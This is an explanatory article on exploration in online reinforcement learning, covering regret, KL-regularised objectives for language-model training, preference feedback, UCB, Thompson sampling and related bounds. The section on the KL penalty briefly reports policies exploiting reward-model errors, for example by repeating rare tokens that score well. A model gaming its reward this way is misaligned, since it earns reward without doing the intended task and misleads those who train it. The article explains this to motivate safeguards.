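# Exploration in online reinforcement learning from scalar rewards and from preference feedback

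## Learning by trial with a reference policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial. It takes an action, receives feedback on that action, and adjusts how it will act next time. It is not shown the right action, and it learns nothing directly about the actions it did not take. The learner therefore has two aims that can conflict. It can exploit, which means taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, which means taking an action it knows little about in case that one is better. A learner that never explores may permanently abandon a good action after two or three unlucky results, while one that explores without restraint keeps taking actions it already has reason to think are poor. The classic remedy is to add an exploration bonus to each action's estimated reward, with a larger bonus when the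 estimate is more uncertain.

*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the simplest form of the problem to medicine, where a doctor wants to find the best of several treatments while giving as few patients as possible an inferior one. Training large language models has since added two features. Feedback is often a choice between two answers instead of a number. Training also starts from a model that already writes well, called the reference policy, so engineers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from it.

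### Contexts, actions and steps

Most of the theory uses a model called the contextual bandit. In each round t, the learner sees a new context x_t, chooses an action a_t, and receives feedback on that action. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) states that every available action has an outcome in that round, but the learner observes only the outcome of the action it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Without contexts, the model reduces to the multi-armed bandit, a row of such machines with unknown payouts.

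The learner improves a policy, a rule that assigns a probability π(a|x) to each action a in each context x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a policy fixed before learning starts.

A Markov decision process extends the contextual bandit by letting the learner's actions affect the situations it faces later. Each episode has H steps. At step h the learner is in a state s_h and takes an action a_h, and the next state depends, with some randomness, on both. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The state is the temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and switching it off now makes the room colder later. The learner therefore has to plan as well as estimate, which is why *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats the contextual bandit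 as the stage between multi-armed bandits and full reinforcement learning.

Language-model training usually fits the simpler bandit model, with the prompt as the context and the whole reply as the action. Lambert describes the usual set-up as a single-step problem because the next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the reply. One can also treat every token (a word or piece of a word) as a step, with the text so far as the state, but the reward still usually arrives once, at the end. Conversations over several turns do need the multi-step model. The main difficulty with the bandit model is that a language model has far more possible replies than a slot machine has levers, and more than any training run could sample.

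### Online learning and its two yardsticks

A learner can work from data that somebody else collected or from data that it collects itself. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes both versions for human preferences. In the offline version, the learner receives a fixed dataset of comparisons between replies that π_ref generated. In the online version, it re-estimates the reward and updates its policy after each round, and the new policy generates replies for the next comparison. Only the online learner has to decide how to explore, because only its choices affect the data it will receive.

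The usual measure of online performance is regret: the total value lost over T rounds relative to always using the best policy. If the best action in some context earns 0.9 on average and the learner takes one that earns 0.5, the round adds 0.4. *Sparse Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (2025) writes the expected total, with f* for the true average reward, as

R_T = E[ Σ_t ( max_a f*(x_t, a) − f*(x_t, a_t) ) ].

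The important property of this sum is how fast it grows. A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. Ignoring constant factors, regret that grows like √T is 100 after ten thousand rounds and 1,000 after a million, while regret that grows like the natural logarithm of T is about 9 and 14 after the same numbers of rounds.

Sample complexity is the number of trials the learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring losses during learning. A laboratory that tests a model in private before release may care only about this number, whereas a service that learns from its own customers also cares about regret. A regret bound also gives a sample complexity, because a policy picked at random from the T used during learning has an expected shortfall equal to the regret divided by T. If regret is √T, reaching a shortfall of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01.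 If regret is log T, reaching the same shortfall takes about 650 rounds. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a conversion of this kind to compare algorithms whose guarantees come in different forms.

A learner can do well by either measure only if the reward of one reply is informative about the reward of another. Theorists therefore assume that the learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, R*. They call this assumption realisability. Many of the resulting bounds contain the logarithm of the number of candidates.

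### Scores and comparisons

With scalar feedback the learner takes one action and receives one number,

r = R*(x, a) + noise,

where the noise averages zero and rarely strays far from it. A checked maths answer is the cleanest case in language-model training. Lambert uses the prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" A short program extracts the model's final answer and compares it with 77. If they match the reward is 1, and otherwise it is 0. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) defines the reward for such tasks as a deterministic function, so for any one reply the noise is zero. The learner is still uncertain, because it has seen the rewards of only the replies it sampled.

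With comparison feedback, the learner proposes two actions, a¹ and a², and receives a binary answer saying which was better. Another of Lambert's prompts asks for an explanation of opportunity cost. No program can mark the reply right or wrong, but a human annotator can read two explanations and choose the better one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives annotators' convenience as the reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also argue in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success in many tasks is hard to define formally, and that a badly specified numerical reward encourages behaviour that earns the reward without achieving the intended goal.

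To connect such choices with rewards, theorists mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another at its share of their combined strength. With strength e^r for an item of reward r, the rule becomes

P(a¹ beats a²) = σ( R*(x, a¹) − R*(x, a²) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two replies with equal reward each win half the time. A reply with reward 0.9 beats one with reward 0.2 with probability σ(0.7), about 0.67, so the worse reply still wins about a third of the time. Because the model gives each reply a single reward, it also rules out circular preferences. Researchers have studied general preference models that allow them. Lambert considers Bradley-Terry a useful approximation that often works well.

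Learning from scores and learning from comparisons can share a single goal. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, analyse both and judge policies by the same function of R*, so the best policy is also the same. The two settings differ in how their learner estimates R*. It picks the candidate function with the smallest squared error when it learns from scores, and the one under which the observed choices were most probable when it learns from comparisons.

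Laboratories that train on human preferences usually fit a reward model, a network that assigns a number to any reply, to a large set of comparisons. They then train the policy using those numbers as rewards. Each number is easy to confuse with a score given directly to the reply, but it is an estimate based on comparisons and may contain errors.

### The penalised objective and its solution

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a context x,

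KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_a π(a|x) log( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ).

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it becomes large when π often takes actions that π_ref almost never takes. The learner's objective is then

J(π) = E[R*(x, a)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over contexts and over the actions that π takes. The number η > 0 is the inverse strength of the penalty: a small η holds the policy close to π_ref and a large η lets it go. Engineers more often write β for 1/η. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and credits Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, and later Korbak and colleagues, with bringing it to language models.

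One rarely gets an exact formula for the best policy in reinforcement learning, but here there is one:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(η R*(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all actions, which makes the probabilities add to one. The proof takes a few lines, and Lambert goes through it step by step. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

R*(x, a) = (1/η) [ log π*(a|x) − log π_ref(a|x) + log Z(x) ].

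Put this into the objective for a single context. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = (1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. In each round, a learner that uses some other policy π_t falls short of the best value by exactly (1/η) KL(π_t‖π*). The KL-regularised regret is the sum of these shortfalls over T rounds, averaged over contexts.

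Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. The reference policy favours the worst of them.

| Reply | π_ref | Reward | π* at η = 1 | π* at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

At η = 1 the three weights are 0.6 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.733, 0.3 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.495 and 0.1 × e^0.9 ≈ 0.246. Dividing each by their sum, 1.473, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises only from 0.36 under π_ref to 0.42. At η = 5 the exponents are five times as large, so reply C has most of the probability and the average reward reaches 0.72.

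Even then the best policy, π*, gives reply A about one time in nine, although the formula assumes that the rewards are known exactly. A policy that always gave reply C would earn 0.9 but incur a penalty of (1/5) log 10 ≈ 0.46, for a net value of 0.44, while π* has a net value of 0.53. So a learner that always takes the highest-reward action has regularised regret of about 0.09 in every round. Measured by reward alone, π* loses 0.18 a round against always giving C, and that loss does not shrink over time. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret may therefore do poorly on ordinary regret, and the two should not be compared as if they were the same quantity.

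The formula also limits how far the policy can move from π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reply can become more than e^η times as probable as under π_ref, and a reply with probability zero under π_ref stays at zero. For η = 5 the factor is about 148, so a reply with probability one in a million under π_ref stays below one in 6,000, however high its reward.

For checked answers, where the reward is 0 or 1, the solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^η. A model that is right 10% of the time becomes right 23% of the time at η = 1 and 94% at η = 5. The relative probabilities among the correct answers stay the same, as do those among the wrong ones.

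### Why comparisons are enough

Adding the same constant c to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change the result of the formula, because each numerator and the sum Z(x) gain the same factor e^(ηc), which cancels. The table above would be the same with rewards of 10.2, 10.5 and 10.9. Regret does not change either, because the net value of every policy rises by c. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

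Comparisons leave this constant undetermined. The Bradley-Terry probability depends on the difference between two rewards, as Lambert points out, so no number of comparisons between replies to one prompt will show whether they are all good or all bad. The learner does not need to know this to optimise the penalised objective. It does need the scale of the differences, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as doubling η. Comparisons provide that scale. If the gap in reward between two replies grows from 0.7 to 1.4, the better one wins 80% of the time instead of 67%. Enough comparisons therefore determine the best policy in principle, just as scores do, but the number needed depends heavily on how far apart the rewards are.

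### What the penalty is for

The theory treats the penalty as part of the goal, but practitioners mostly add it as a safeguard. Their first reason, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, is that a policy trained only to raise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a statistical explanation. The reward model learned from replies of a certain kind, and the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model's estimates have some support. Lambert gives the example of policies that leave this region and repeat rare tokens, because a quirk of the reward model's training gives such text a high score.

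Bai and colleagues found experimental evidence of the problem in 2022 work that Lambert describes. They split a preference dataset in two and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and used the second as a check. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

Another reason is that the starting model has abilities worth keeping. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) reports that unconstrained optimisation often ends in incoherent or meaningless text. Zhao and colleagues cite the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier skills during preference training, including drops on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K after one kind of unregularised training. Divergence from the starting model seems to be the right quantity to monitor. In experiments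 by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which Lambert summarises, the KL divergence between the original and trained models accounted for most of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The three researchers also found that online reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point anyway, which weakens the case for using an explicit penalty to prevent forgetting.

The penalty also holds back a policy that has found something better. When a program checks the answers, there is no reward model to exploit, and many developers have decided that the penalty is not worth keeping. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning models trained without it, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets β to zero. In the notation used here, setting β to zero corresponds to the limit of infinite η, where the objective is plain reward and the exponential formula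 no longer applies.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) instead keeps the KL penalty for long training runs on reasoning tasks, arguing that it stabilises learning and preserves variety in the model's outputs. According to that paper, the argument for removing the penalty often applies to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, and is weaker for models that start with a better initial policy. In its experiments, however, the penalty came to dominate the objective as training went on, and progress slowed. The remedy was to replace π_ref periodically with a recent copy of the policy. The penalty is much less disputed in preference training with a learned reward model, where Lambert reports that most implementations still used one in 2026.

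## Exploration from noisy scalar rewards, 1985 to 2022

With no reference policy to stay near, the best policy always takes the action with the highest average reward in each context. A greedy learner estimates each action's average reward from the trials so far and takes the action with the highest estimate. It can fail to learn the best policy even when there are only two actions.

### How a greedy learner gets stuck

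*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example. Action 1 always pays 0.5. Action 2 pays 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The learner tries each action once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, action 2 pays 0 on its first trial. Its estimate is then 0 against 0.5 for action 1, so the learner never takes action 2 again and never corrects the estimate. On average, it earns 0.25 less per round than it would by taking action 2, or about 2,500 less over ten thousand rounds.

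Bad luck in later rounds has the same effect. If action 2 gives a reward of 1 and then 0 twice, its average drops to 1/3 and the learner abandons it. The total probability of getting stuck is 1/3 when ties go to action 2, so expected regret grows like T/12. If the learner saw both actions' rewards in every round, however, the greedy rule would soon find the better action.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this happens in general. They define a decoy as a candidate reward function that makes some inferior action look best while giving that action its true average reward. In the example, a function that gives action 2 an average reward of only 0.3 is a decoy, because trials of action 1 look the same under it as under the true function. For finite sets of candidate functions, they proved that greedy choice has sublinear regret from any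 starting data if there is no decoy. If there is one, a learner that starts with one trial of each action has a positive chance, possibly a very small one, of staying on the wrong action forever. Almost every bandit problem with linear rewards and no contexts has a decoy. Linear problems with sufficiently varied contexts are an exception, because different actions look best in different contexts, so the learner collects the missing data.

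Greedy choice can also do well when there are many good actions. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, found that it quickly settles on one of them while an algorithm that explores more is still testing the rest. In one problem with a continuous range of actions, their regret bound for greedy choice is lower than the bound for a rate-optimal algorithm until about round 12,000.

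The simplest fix is to force some random trials. A learner can test every action equally often at the start and then commit to the apparent winner, or it can take a random action with a small probability ε in each round (ε-greedy). *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows that either method, with a suitable schedule, has regret of order T^(2/3) in the worst case. After a million rounds, that is ten times √T, ignoring constants. Both methods waste trials on actions that the data already show to be poor.

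### Deriving UCB

The upper confidence bound (UCB) method explores the actions that might still be best. Suppose there are K actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Action a has true average reward μ(a). Before round t, the learner has taken it N_t(a) times and received an average reward of μ̂_t(a).

The derivation starts with a confidence interval. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent rewards differs from the true average by more than b with probability at most 2 exp(−2nb²). Choosing b = √(2 log T / n) makes this probability 2/T⁴. There are K actions and at most T possible values of n for each, so when K is less than T, all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2/T². Hoeffding's inequality requires a fixed n, but N_t(a) depends on earlier rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* handles this by treating each action's rewards as if they were written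 on a tape in advance, so that the inequality applies to the first n rewards on the tape, for every n.

The learner then takes the action with the highest upper end of its interval:

UCB_t(a) = μ̂_t(a) + b_t(a), where b_t(a) = √(2 log T / N_t(a)).

This is optimism: the learner acts as if each action were as good as the data still allow. To see why it works, let a* be the best action and a_t the one that the learner takes. While the intervals hold,

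μ(a_t) + 2b_t(a_t) ≥ UCB_t(a_t) ≥ UCB_t(a*) ≥ μ(a*).

The first inequality holds because the estimate exceeds the truth by at most b_t(a_t), the second because the learner chose a_t, and the third because the true average of a* lies inside its interval. So the loss in the round is at most 2b_t(a_t). The learner can therefore choose an action much worse than the best only when that action's bonus is large, and the new trial then shrinks the bonus.

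It remains to add up the losses. The successive bonuses of action a are √(2 log T) times 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and the first N terms of that series add up to at most 2√N. Action a thus costs at most 4√(2 log T · N_T(a)) in total. The counts N_T(a) add up to T, and the sum of their square roots is largest when all K counts are equal, where it is √(KT). The total regret is at most

4 √(2KT log T),

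plus at most K for the first trial of each action.

In the two-action example with T = 10,000, suppose again that action 2 pays 0 on its first trial. Action 2's upper bound is then 0 + 4.29 = 4.29 and action 1's is 0.5 + 4.29 = 4.79, so the learner takes action 1 in round three. That lowers action 1's upper bound to 3.53, which is below 4.29, so the learner returns to action 2 in round four.

No algorithm can guarantee worst-case regret much below √(KT). The proof in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* uses K coins, one of which lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2 while the others are fair. Finding the biased coin takes on the order of K/ε² tosses. When ε is near √(K/T), T rounds are not enough, and the learner loses about ε in a typical round, for a total of order √(KT). Ji and colleagues credit Audibert and Bubeck's 2009 MOSS algorithm with removing the remaining logarithmic factor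 from the upper bound and matching this limit.

### Logarithmic regret when the gaps are fixed

The same argument gives a very different rate for a single fixed problem. Let Δ(a) = μ(a*) − μ(a) be the gap of action a. The learner takes a only while Δ(a) ≤ 2b_t(a), and the bonus b_t(a) falls below Δ(a)/2 after 8 log T / Δ(a)² trials of a. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) gives the same count, by which point the upper bound of a has dropped below the best action's true average. Each trial adds Δ(a) to the regret, so action a contributes about 8 log T / Δ(a) in total. With the gap of 0.25 in the example, this bound is about 295 after ten thousand rounds and 442 after a million.

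The two rates are consistent because the logarithmic rate is for a single problem, whose gap stays fixed as T increases, while the other is for all problems at once, including those with the hardest gap for each T. When the gap is small, the logarithmic bound is too large to be useful. With a gap of 0.01 and T = 10,000, it is over 7,000, though always taking the worse of two actions would give a regret of only 100. The hardest gap for that T is about 0.086, where both calculations give about 860. As T grows, the hardest gap shrinks like √(log T / T), and the regret at that gap grows like √(T log T).

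The logarithmic rate came first. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that no learner with low regret on every problem can do better than

R_T / log T ≥ Σ_a Δ(a) / KL(a, a*) as T grows,

where the sum runs over the inferior actions and KL(a, a*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reward distribution of a to that of a*. Their proof compares the real problem with an altered one in which action a is slightly better than a*. After N trials of a, the evidence separating the two problems is about N × KL(a, a*). A learner that stops testing a before this evidence reaches log T will too often miss the better action in the altered problem.

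Lai and Robbins also built rules that reach the limit. Each rule keeps a "leader", the action with the highest estimate among those with enough trials, and tries another action if its upper confidence bound reaches the leader's estimate. The bounds were hard to compute, and the guarantee held only as the number of rounds went to infinity. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved a logarithmic bound that holds after any number of rounds for a simple rule called UCB1. UCB1 is the rule derived above with the current round number in place of T, so the learner doesn't need to know in advance how long it will run.

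UCB1's simplicity comes with a larger constant in its bound. If one action gives a reward of 1 half the time and another does so three-quarters of the time, the Lai-Robbins limit is about 7 log T trials of the worse action, while the UCB1 bound is 128 log T. Auer and colleagues ran simulations on seven problems with two or ten actions, averaging 100 runs of 100,000 rounds each. A well-tuned version of ε-greedy with a decreasing ε did best on most of them, but its performance fell quickly when the tuning was off, and its guarantee requires a lower bound on the gap between the best two actions. A variant of UCB1 that used each action's estimated variance did about as well on most problems without such tuning, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a bound for it.

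A KL penalty can give a logarithmic rate that does not depend on gaps, but for a different reason and under a different measure of regret.

### Linear rewards and the elliptical bonus

UCB learns about each action separately, so it doesn't help when there are more actions than rounds. To do better, the learner has to use the rewards of one action to estimate those of others. The simplest way is to describe each context-action pair by a feature vector φ(x, a) of d numbers and assume that the average reward is linear in it: R*(x, a) = θ*·φ(x, a), where θ* is unknown.

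The learner estimates θ* by regression. It also keeps a matrix that records which directions it has tested,

Σ_t = λI + Σ_{i<t} φ(x_i, a_i) φ(x_i, a_i)ᵀ,

where λ > 0 is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. The values of θ that fit the data well form an ellipsoid around the estimate, short in the directions that the learner has tested often and long in the others. The bonus is proportional to how far the ellipsoid extends in the direction of φ(x, a):

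bonus = β √( φ(x, a)ᵀ Σ_t⁻¹ φ(x, a) ).

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the learner has tried only the vector (1, 0), a hundred times. The square root is then about 0.1 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1), and 0.8 for (0.6, 0.8), which the learner has never tried but which overlaps with (1, 0). If every action has its own feature, the square root becomes 1/√(N_t(a) + λ), and the rule is again UCB.

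The regret proof follows the same steps. The loss in a round is at most twice the bonus. Each round multiplies the determinant of Σ_t by one plus the square of the bonus's square-root term, and the determinant cannot grow faster than roughly (T/d)^d. These squares, each capped at 1, therefore add up to order d log T. With β of order √(d log T), the total regret is of order d√T, up to logarithms, regardless of the number of actions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published the standard version of this analysis in 2011.

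*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) explains why these proofs are similar. It derives the regret bounds for UCB-type algorithms from one condition, that with high probability every action's true average reward stays within the confidence radius around its estimate. The argument also covers linear rewards and Gaussian processes (a flexible model of smooth functions), provided that there are finitely many actions and that repeated trials of an action shrink its radius.

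### General reward functions and the eluder dimension

For nonlinear reward models, the learner can keep the set of candidate functions that still fit the data and take the action with the highest reward under any function in the set. How well this works depends on how often the remaining functions can match on all the data seen so far and still differ on the next action. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure this.

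Zhao and colleagues use a version that starts from the uncertainty about a context and action, given the data before round t:

U_t(x, a) = sup over R₁, R₂ of |R₁(x, a) − R₂(x, a)| / √( λ + Σ_{i<t} (R₁(x_i, a_i) − R₂(x_i, a_i))² ),

where R₁ and R₂ range over all pairs of candidates. It is large when two candidates that nearly agree on the past data disagree strongly about (x, a). The eluder dimension is the largest possible sum of capped squared uncertainties:

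d_E = sup over all sequences (x₁, a₁), …, (x_T, a_T) of Σ_t min(1, U_t(x_t, a_t)²).

For linear rewards, U_t is at most the elliptical square root, up to a rescaling of λ. The original definition of the eluder dimension, which *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) restates, counts surprises instead of adding up their sizes. It is the length of the longest sequence of points such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each point has two candidates that differ by at most ε′ on the earlier points (in root-sum-of-squares) but by more than ε′ on that point.

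The regret bound again follows from optimism. Suppose there are M candidates, and the list contains every candidate whose total squared distance from the best fit, over the past data, is at most β². For some β² of order log(MT), the true function R* stays on the list with high probability. The optimistic candidate and R* are then both on the list, so they differ at the chosen action by at most U_t × √(λ + 4β²). Summing over rounds gives regret of order √(d_E T log M), up to logarithmic factors.

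The two complexity terms measure different things. Suppose there are M actions and M candidate functions, where function i assigns reward 1 to action i and 0 to every other action. Then log M is small, and one successful trial identifies the function, but the learner may have to try nearly every action to find the rewarding one. The eluder dimension in its original form is M − 1, which *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) gives as the upper bound for any class of M functions.

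For linear functions of d features, the bound is of order d log(1/ε). *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) corrects earlier statements of this bound, which left a scale factor out of the logarithm. For quadratic functions, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) gives a bound that grows like the square of the number of features. The eluder dimension of even a single rectified linear unit, the basic component of many neural networks, can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which makes the regret bound of little use.

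### Optimism over several steps

In a Markov decision process, uncertainty about a distant state must raise the estimated value of the first step toward it. A bonus on the immediate reward is not enough, because the only valuable reward may be ten steps away, at the end of a path where every early step looks worthless.

Optimistic value iteration does this by working backwards. For each state s and action a, the learner keeps an estimated reward r̂ and estimated probabilities P̂ of the next state. Starting from the last step H and moving to the first, it computes

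Q_h(s, a) = min{ H, r̂(s, a) + b(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̂(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) }, with V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a).

V is zero beyond the last step. The bonus b(s, a) is of order H√(log T / N(s, a)), large enough to cover errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities. If V_{h+1} is at least the true optimal value, so is V_h, and by induction the values are optimistic at every step. A bonus at the end of the path raises the value of every state that leads there. The learner follows this plan for an episode, updates its counts and plans again.

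LSVI-UCB, which stands for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, extends the method to problems with too many states to count. Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan published it in 2020. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in a feature vector φ(s, a) of length d. At each step h, again from last to first, the algorithm fits a weight vector ŵ_h by regression. The target for each past visit is the reward received plus V_{h+1} at the state that followed. The estimate then gets an elliptical bonus:

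Q_h(s, a) = min{ H, ŵ_h·φ(s, a) + β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Σ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) ) }.

The regret over T episodes is of order d^(3/2) H² √T, up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of states. The regression targets use V_{h+1}, which is itself estimated from the same data, so the confidence argument has to hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. This requires a larger β, which adds a factor of √d to the regret compared with the linear bandit. The linear assumption is also much stronger here than in the bandit, because it restricts the transitions as well as the rewards.

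### Thompson sampling and its feel-good variant

Thompson sampling dates from 1933, half a century before UCB, and explores by randomising over hypotheses. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each round it draws one function from the current posterior and takes the action with the highest reward under that function. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high draw, so the learner tries it, but less often as evidence against it accumulates.

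In the two-action example, suppose the learner knows that action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and starts with a uniform prior over action 2's success rate. After one failure, the posterior probability that this rate is above 0.5 is 1/4. The learner therefore takes action 2 in the next round with probability 1/4, whereas the greedy learner would never take it again. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* reports that a version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to the Lai-Robbins limit, including its constant.

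Thompson sampling can explore too slowly because it tries each action only as often as that action is likely to be best under the posterior. Suppose 10,000 hypotheses, all equally likely under the prior, agree that action 1 gives a reward of 0.5. Action 2 gives 1 under the true hypothesis and 0 under all the others. Trying action 1 teaches the learner nothing, so it tries action 2 once in 10,000 rounds on average and loses 0.5 in each round until then. An optimistic learner would try action 2 immediately because its reward could be 1. A Bayesian would not count the delay as a failure, since the true hypothesis had only one chance in 10,000 under the prior and regret averaged over the prior is low. But the delay means that Thompson sampling cannot guarantee low regret under every hypothesis.

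Zhang's feel-good Thompson sampling, published in 2022, corrects this by favouring hypotheses that promise high rewards. After t rounds the weight of a candidate R is proportional to

prior(R) × exp( −c Σ_i (R(x_i, a_i) − r_i)² + λ Σ_i max_a R(x_i, a) ),

where c and λ are positive constants and r_i is the reward in round i. The first sum penalises poor fit, as an ordinary posterior with Gaussian noise does. The second rewards optimism about the contexts seen so far. In the example, the true hypothesis promises 1 in every round and the others promise 0.5, so its relative weight grows by a factor of e^(λ/2) per round. With λ = 0.1, it outweighs all the others combined after about 184 rounds. If λ is too large, however, the learner keeps believing in attractive hypotheses that the data contradict, so λ has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

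### Inverse-gap weighting

Another approach needs neither confidence sets nor posteriors. In inverse-gap weighting, which Foster and Rakhlin analysed for general reward functions in 2020 under the name SquareCB, the learner fits a single function R̂ to the data and finds the action â with the highest predicted reward. It gives every other action the probability

p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ (R̂(x, â) − R̂(x, a)) ),

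and gives the remaining probability to â. The number γ controls how strongly the learner favours actions with high predictions. With predictions of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and γ = 50, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.125 and 0.036.

Randomising in this way links regret to prediction error. In every round, whatever the true rewards are, the expected loss is at most

2K/γ + (γ/4) × (expected squared error of R̂ at the chosen action).

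To see why, suppose the learner rarely takes the best action. Then its prediction for that action must be well below the highest prediction. If the action is better than â, the prediction for one of the two must be badly wrong. The probabilities p(a) are just large enough that a large expected loss implies a large expected squared error. Summing over rounds bounds regret in terms of total prediction error, which reduces exploration to a prediction problem. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* shows that, for M candidates and bounded rewards, a suitable online prediction method has total expected squared error of order log M, even when the contexts arrive in an arbitrary order. The best choice of γ then gives regret of order √(KT log M).

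Eluder dimension does not enter this bound, but K does, so the basic method is impractical for choosing among a language model's replies.

### Guarantees and computing cost

The table gives worst-case regret without logarithms in T. M is the number of candidate reward functions, and T counts episodes for LSVI-UCB.

| Method | Setting | Regret | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | K separate actions | √(KT) | Compare K averages and bonuses |
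| Linear optimism | d features | d√T | Update a d × d matrix and compute a bonus for each action |
| Optimism over a general class | Eluder dimension d_E | √(d_E T log M) | Search the confidence set for each action |
| Thompson sampling | d features | d^(3/2) √T | One posterior draw and one maximisation |
| Feel-good Thompson sampling | d features | d√T | One draw from a modified posterior |
| Inverse-gap weighting | K actions, any class | √(KT log M) | One fitted function and K predictions |
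| LSVI-UCB | d features, H steps | d^(3/2) H² √T | H regressions with bonuses |

For linear rewards, the guarantee for ordinary Thompson sampling is worse than the one for optimism by a factor of √d, and the standard proof of even this weaker guarantee widens the posterior. The feel-good variant recovers the better rate, but its extra term usually leaves the posterior without a closed form, so the learner has to sample from it approximately. Optimism over a general class has a good bound when d_E is small, but finding the most optimistic function that fits the data can be intractable, and nobody can do it exactly for large neural networks. Inverse-gap weighting needs only ordinary regression, which makes it the easiest of the general methods to run when the number of actions is modest.

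### Two meanings of "KL-UCB"

The name KL-UCB now refers to two unrelated uses of the KL divergence. In the older use, KL measures how well a hypothesis fits the observed rewards. The confidence bounds of Lai and Robbins already depended on it, as Chan (2020) notes in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. The KL-UCB algorithm that Garivier and Cappé published in 2011 applies the idea to rewards between 0 and 1. The upper bound for action a is the largest q that satisfies

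N_t(a) × KL(μ̂_t(a), q) ≤ log t,

where KL compares two coins with success rates μ̂_t(a) and q. This interval is much tighter near 0 and 1. If an action has failed 50 times out of 50 by round 1,000, its upper bound is 0.13, while UCB1 would still put it at 0.53.

*Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Filippi, Cappé and Garivier, 2011) introduced KL-UCRL, the counterpart for Markov decision processes. It modifies an earlier algorithm, UCRL2, which considers all transition probabilities within a certain distance of the estimates and plans for the most favourable ones. UCRL2 uses the sum of absolute differences as its distance, so it can assign probability zero to a transition that the learner has observed. It also keeps giving a bonus to moves towards the best state long after the data suggest that they are impossible. KL-UCRL replaces the distance with the condition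 KL(P̂, P) ≤ C/N(s, a), where C sets the confidence level. This prevents the first error and greatly reduces the second. KL-UCRL has a regret bound of the same order as that of UCRL2, but it performed markedly better on two standard test problems, RiverSwim and SixArms.

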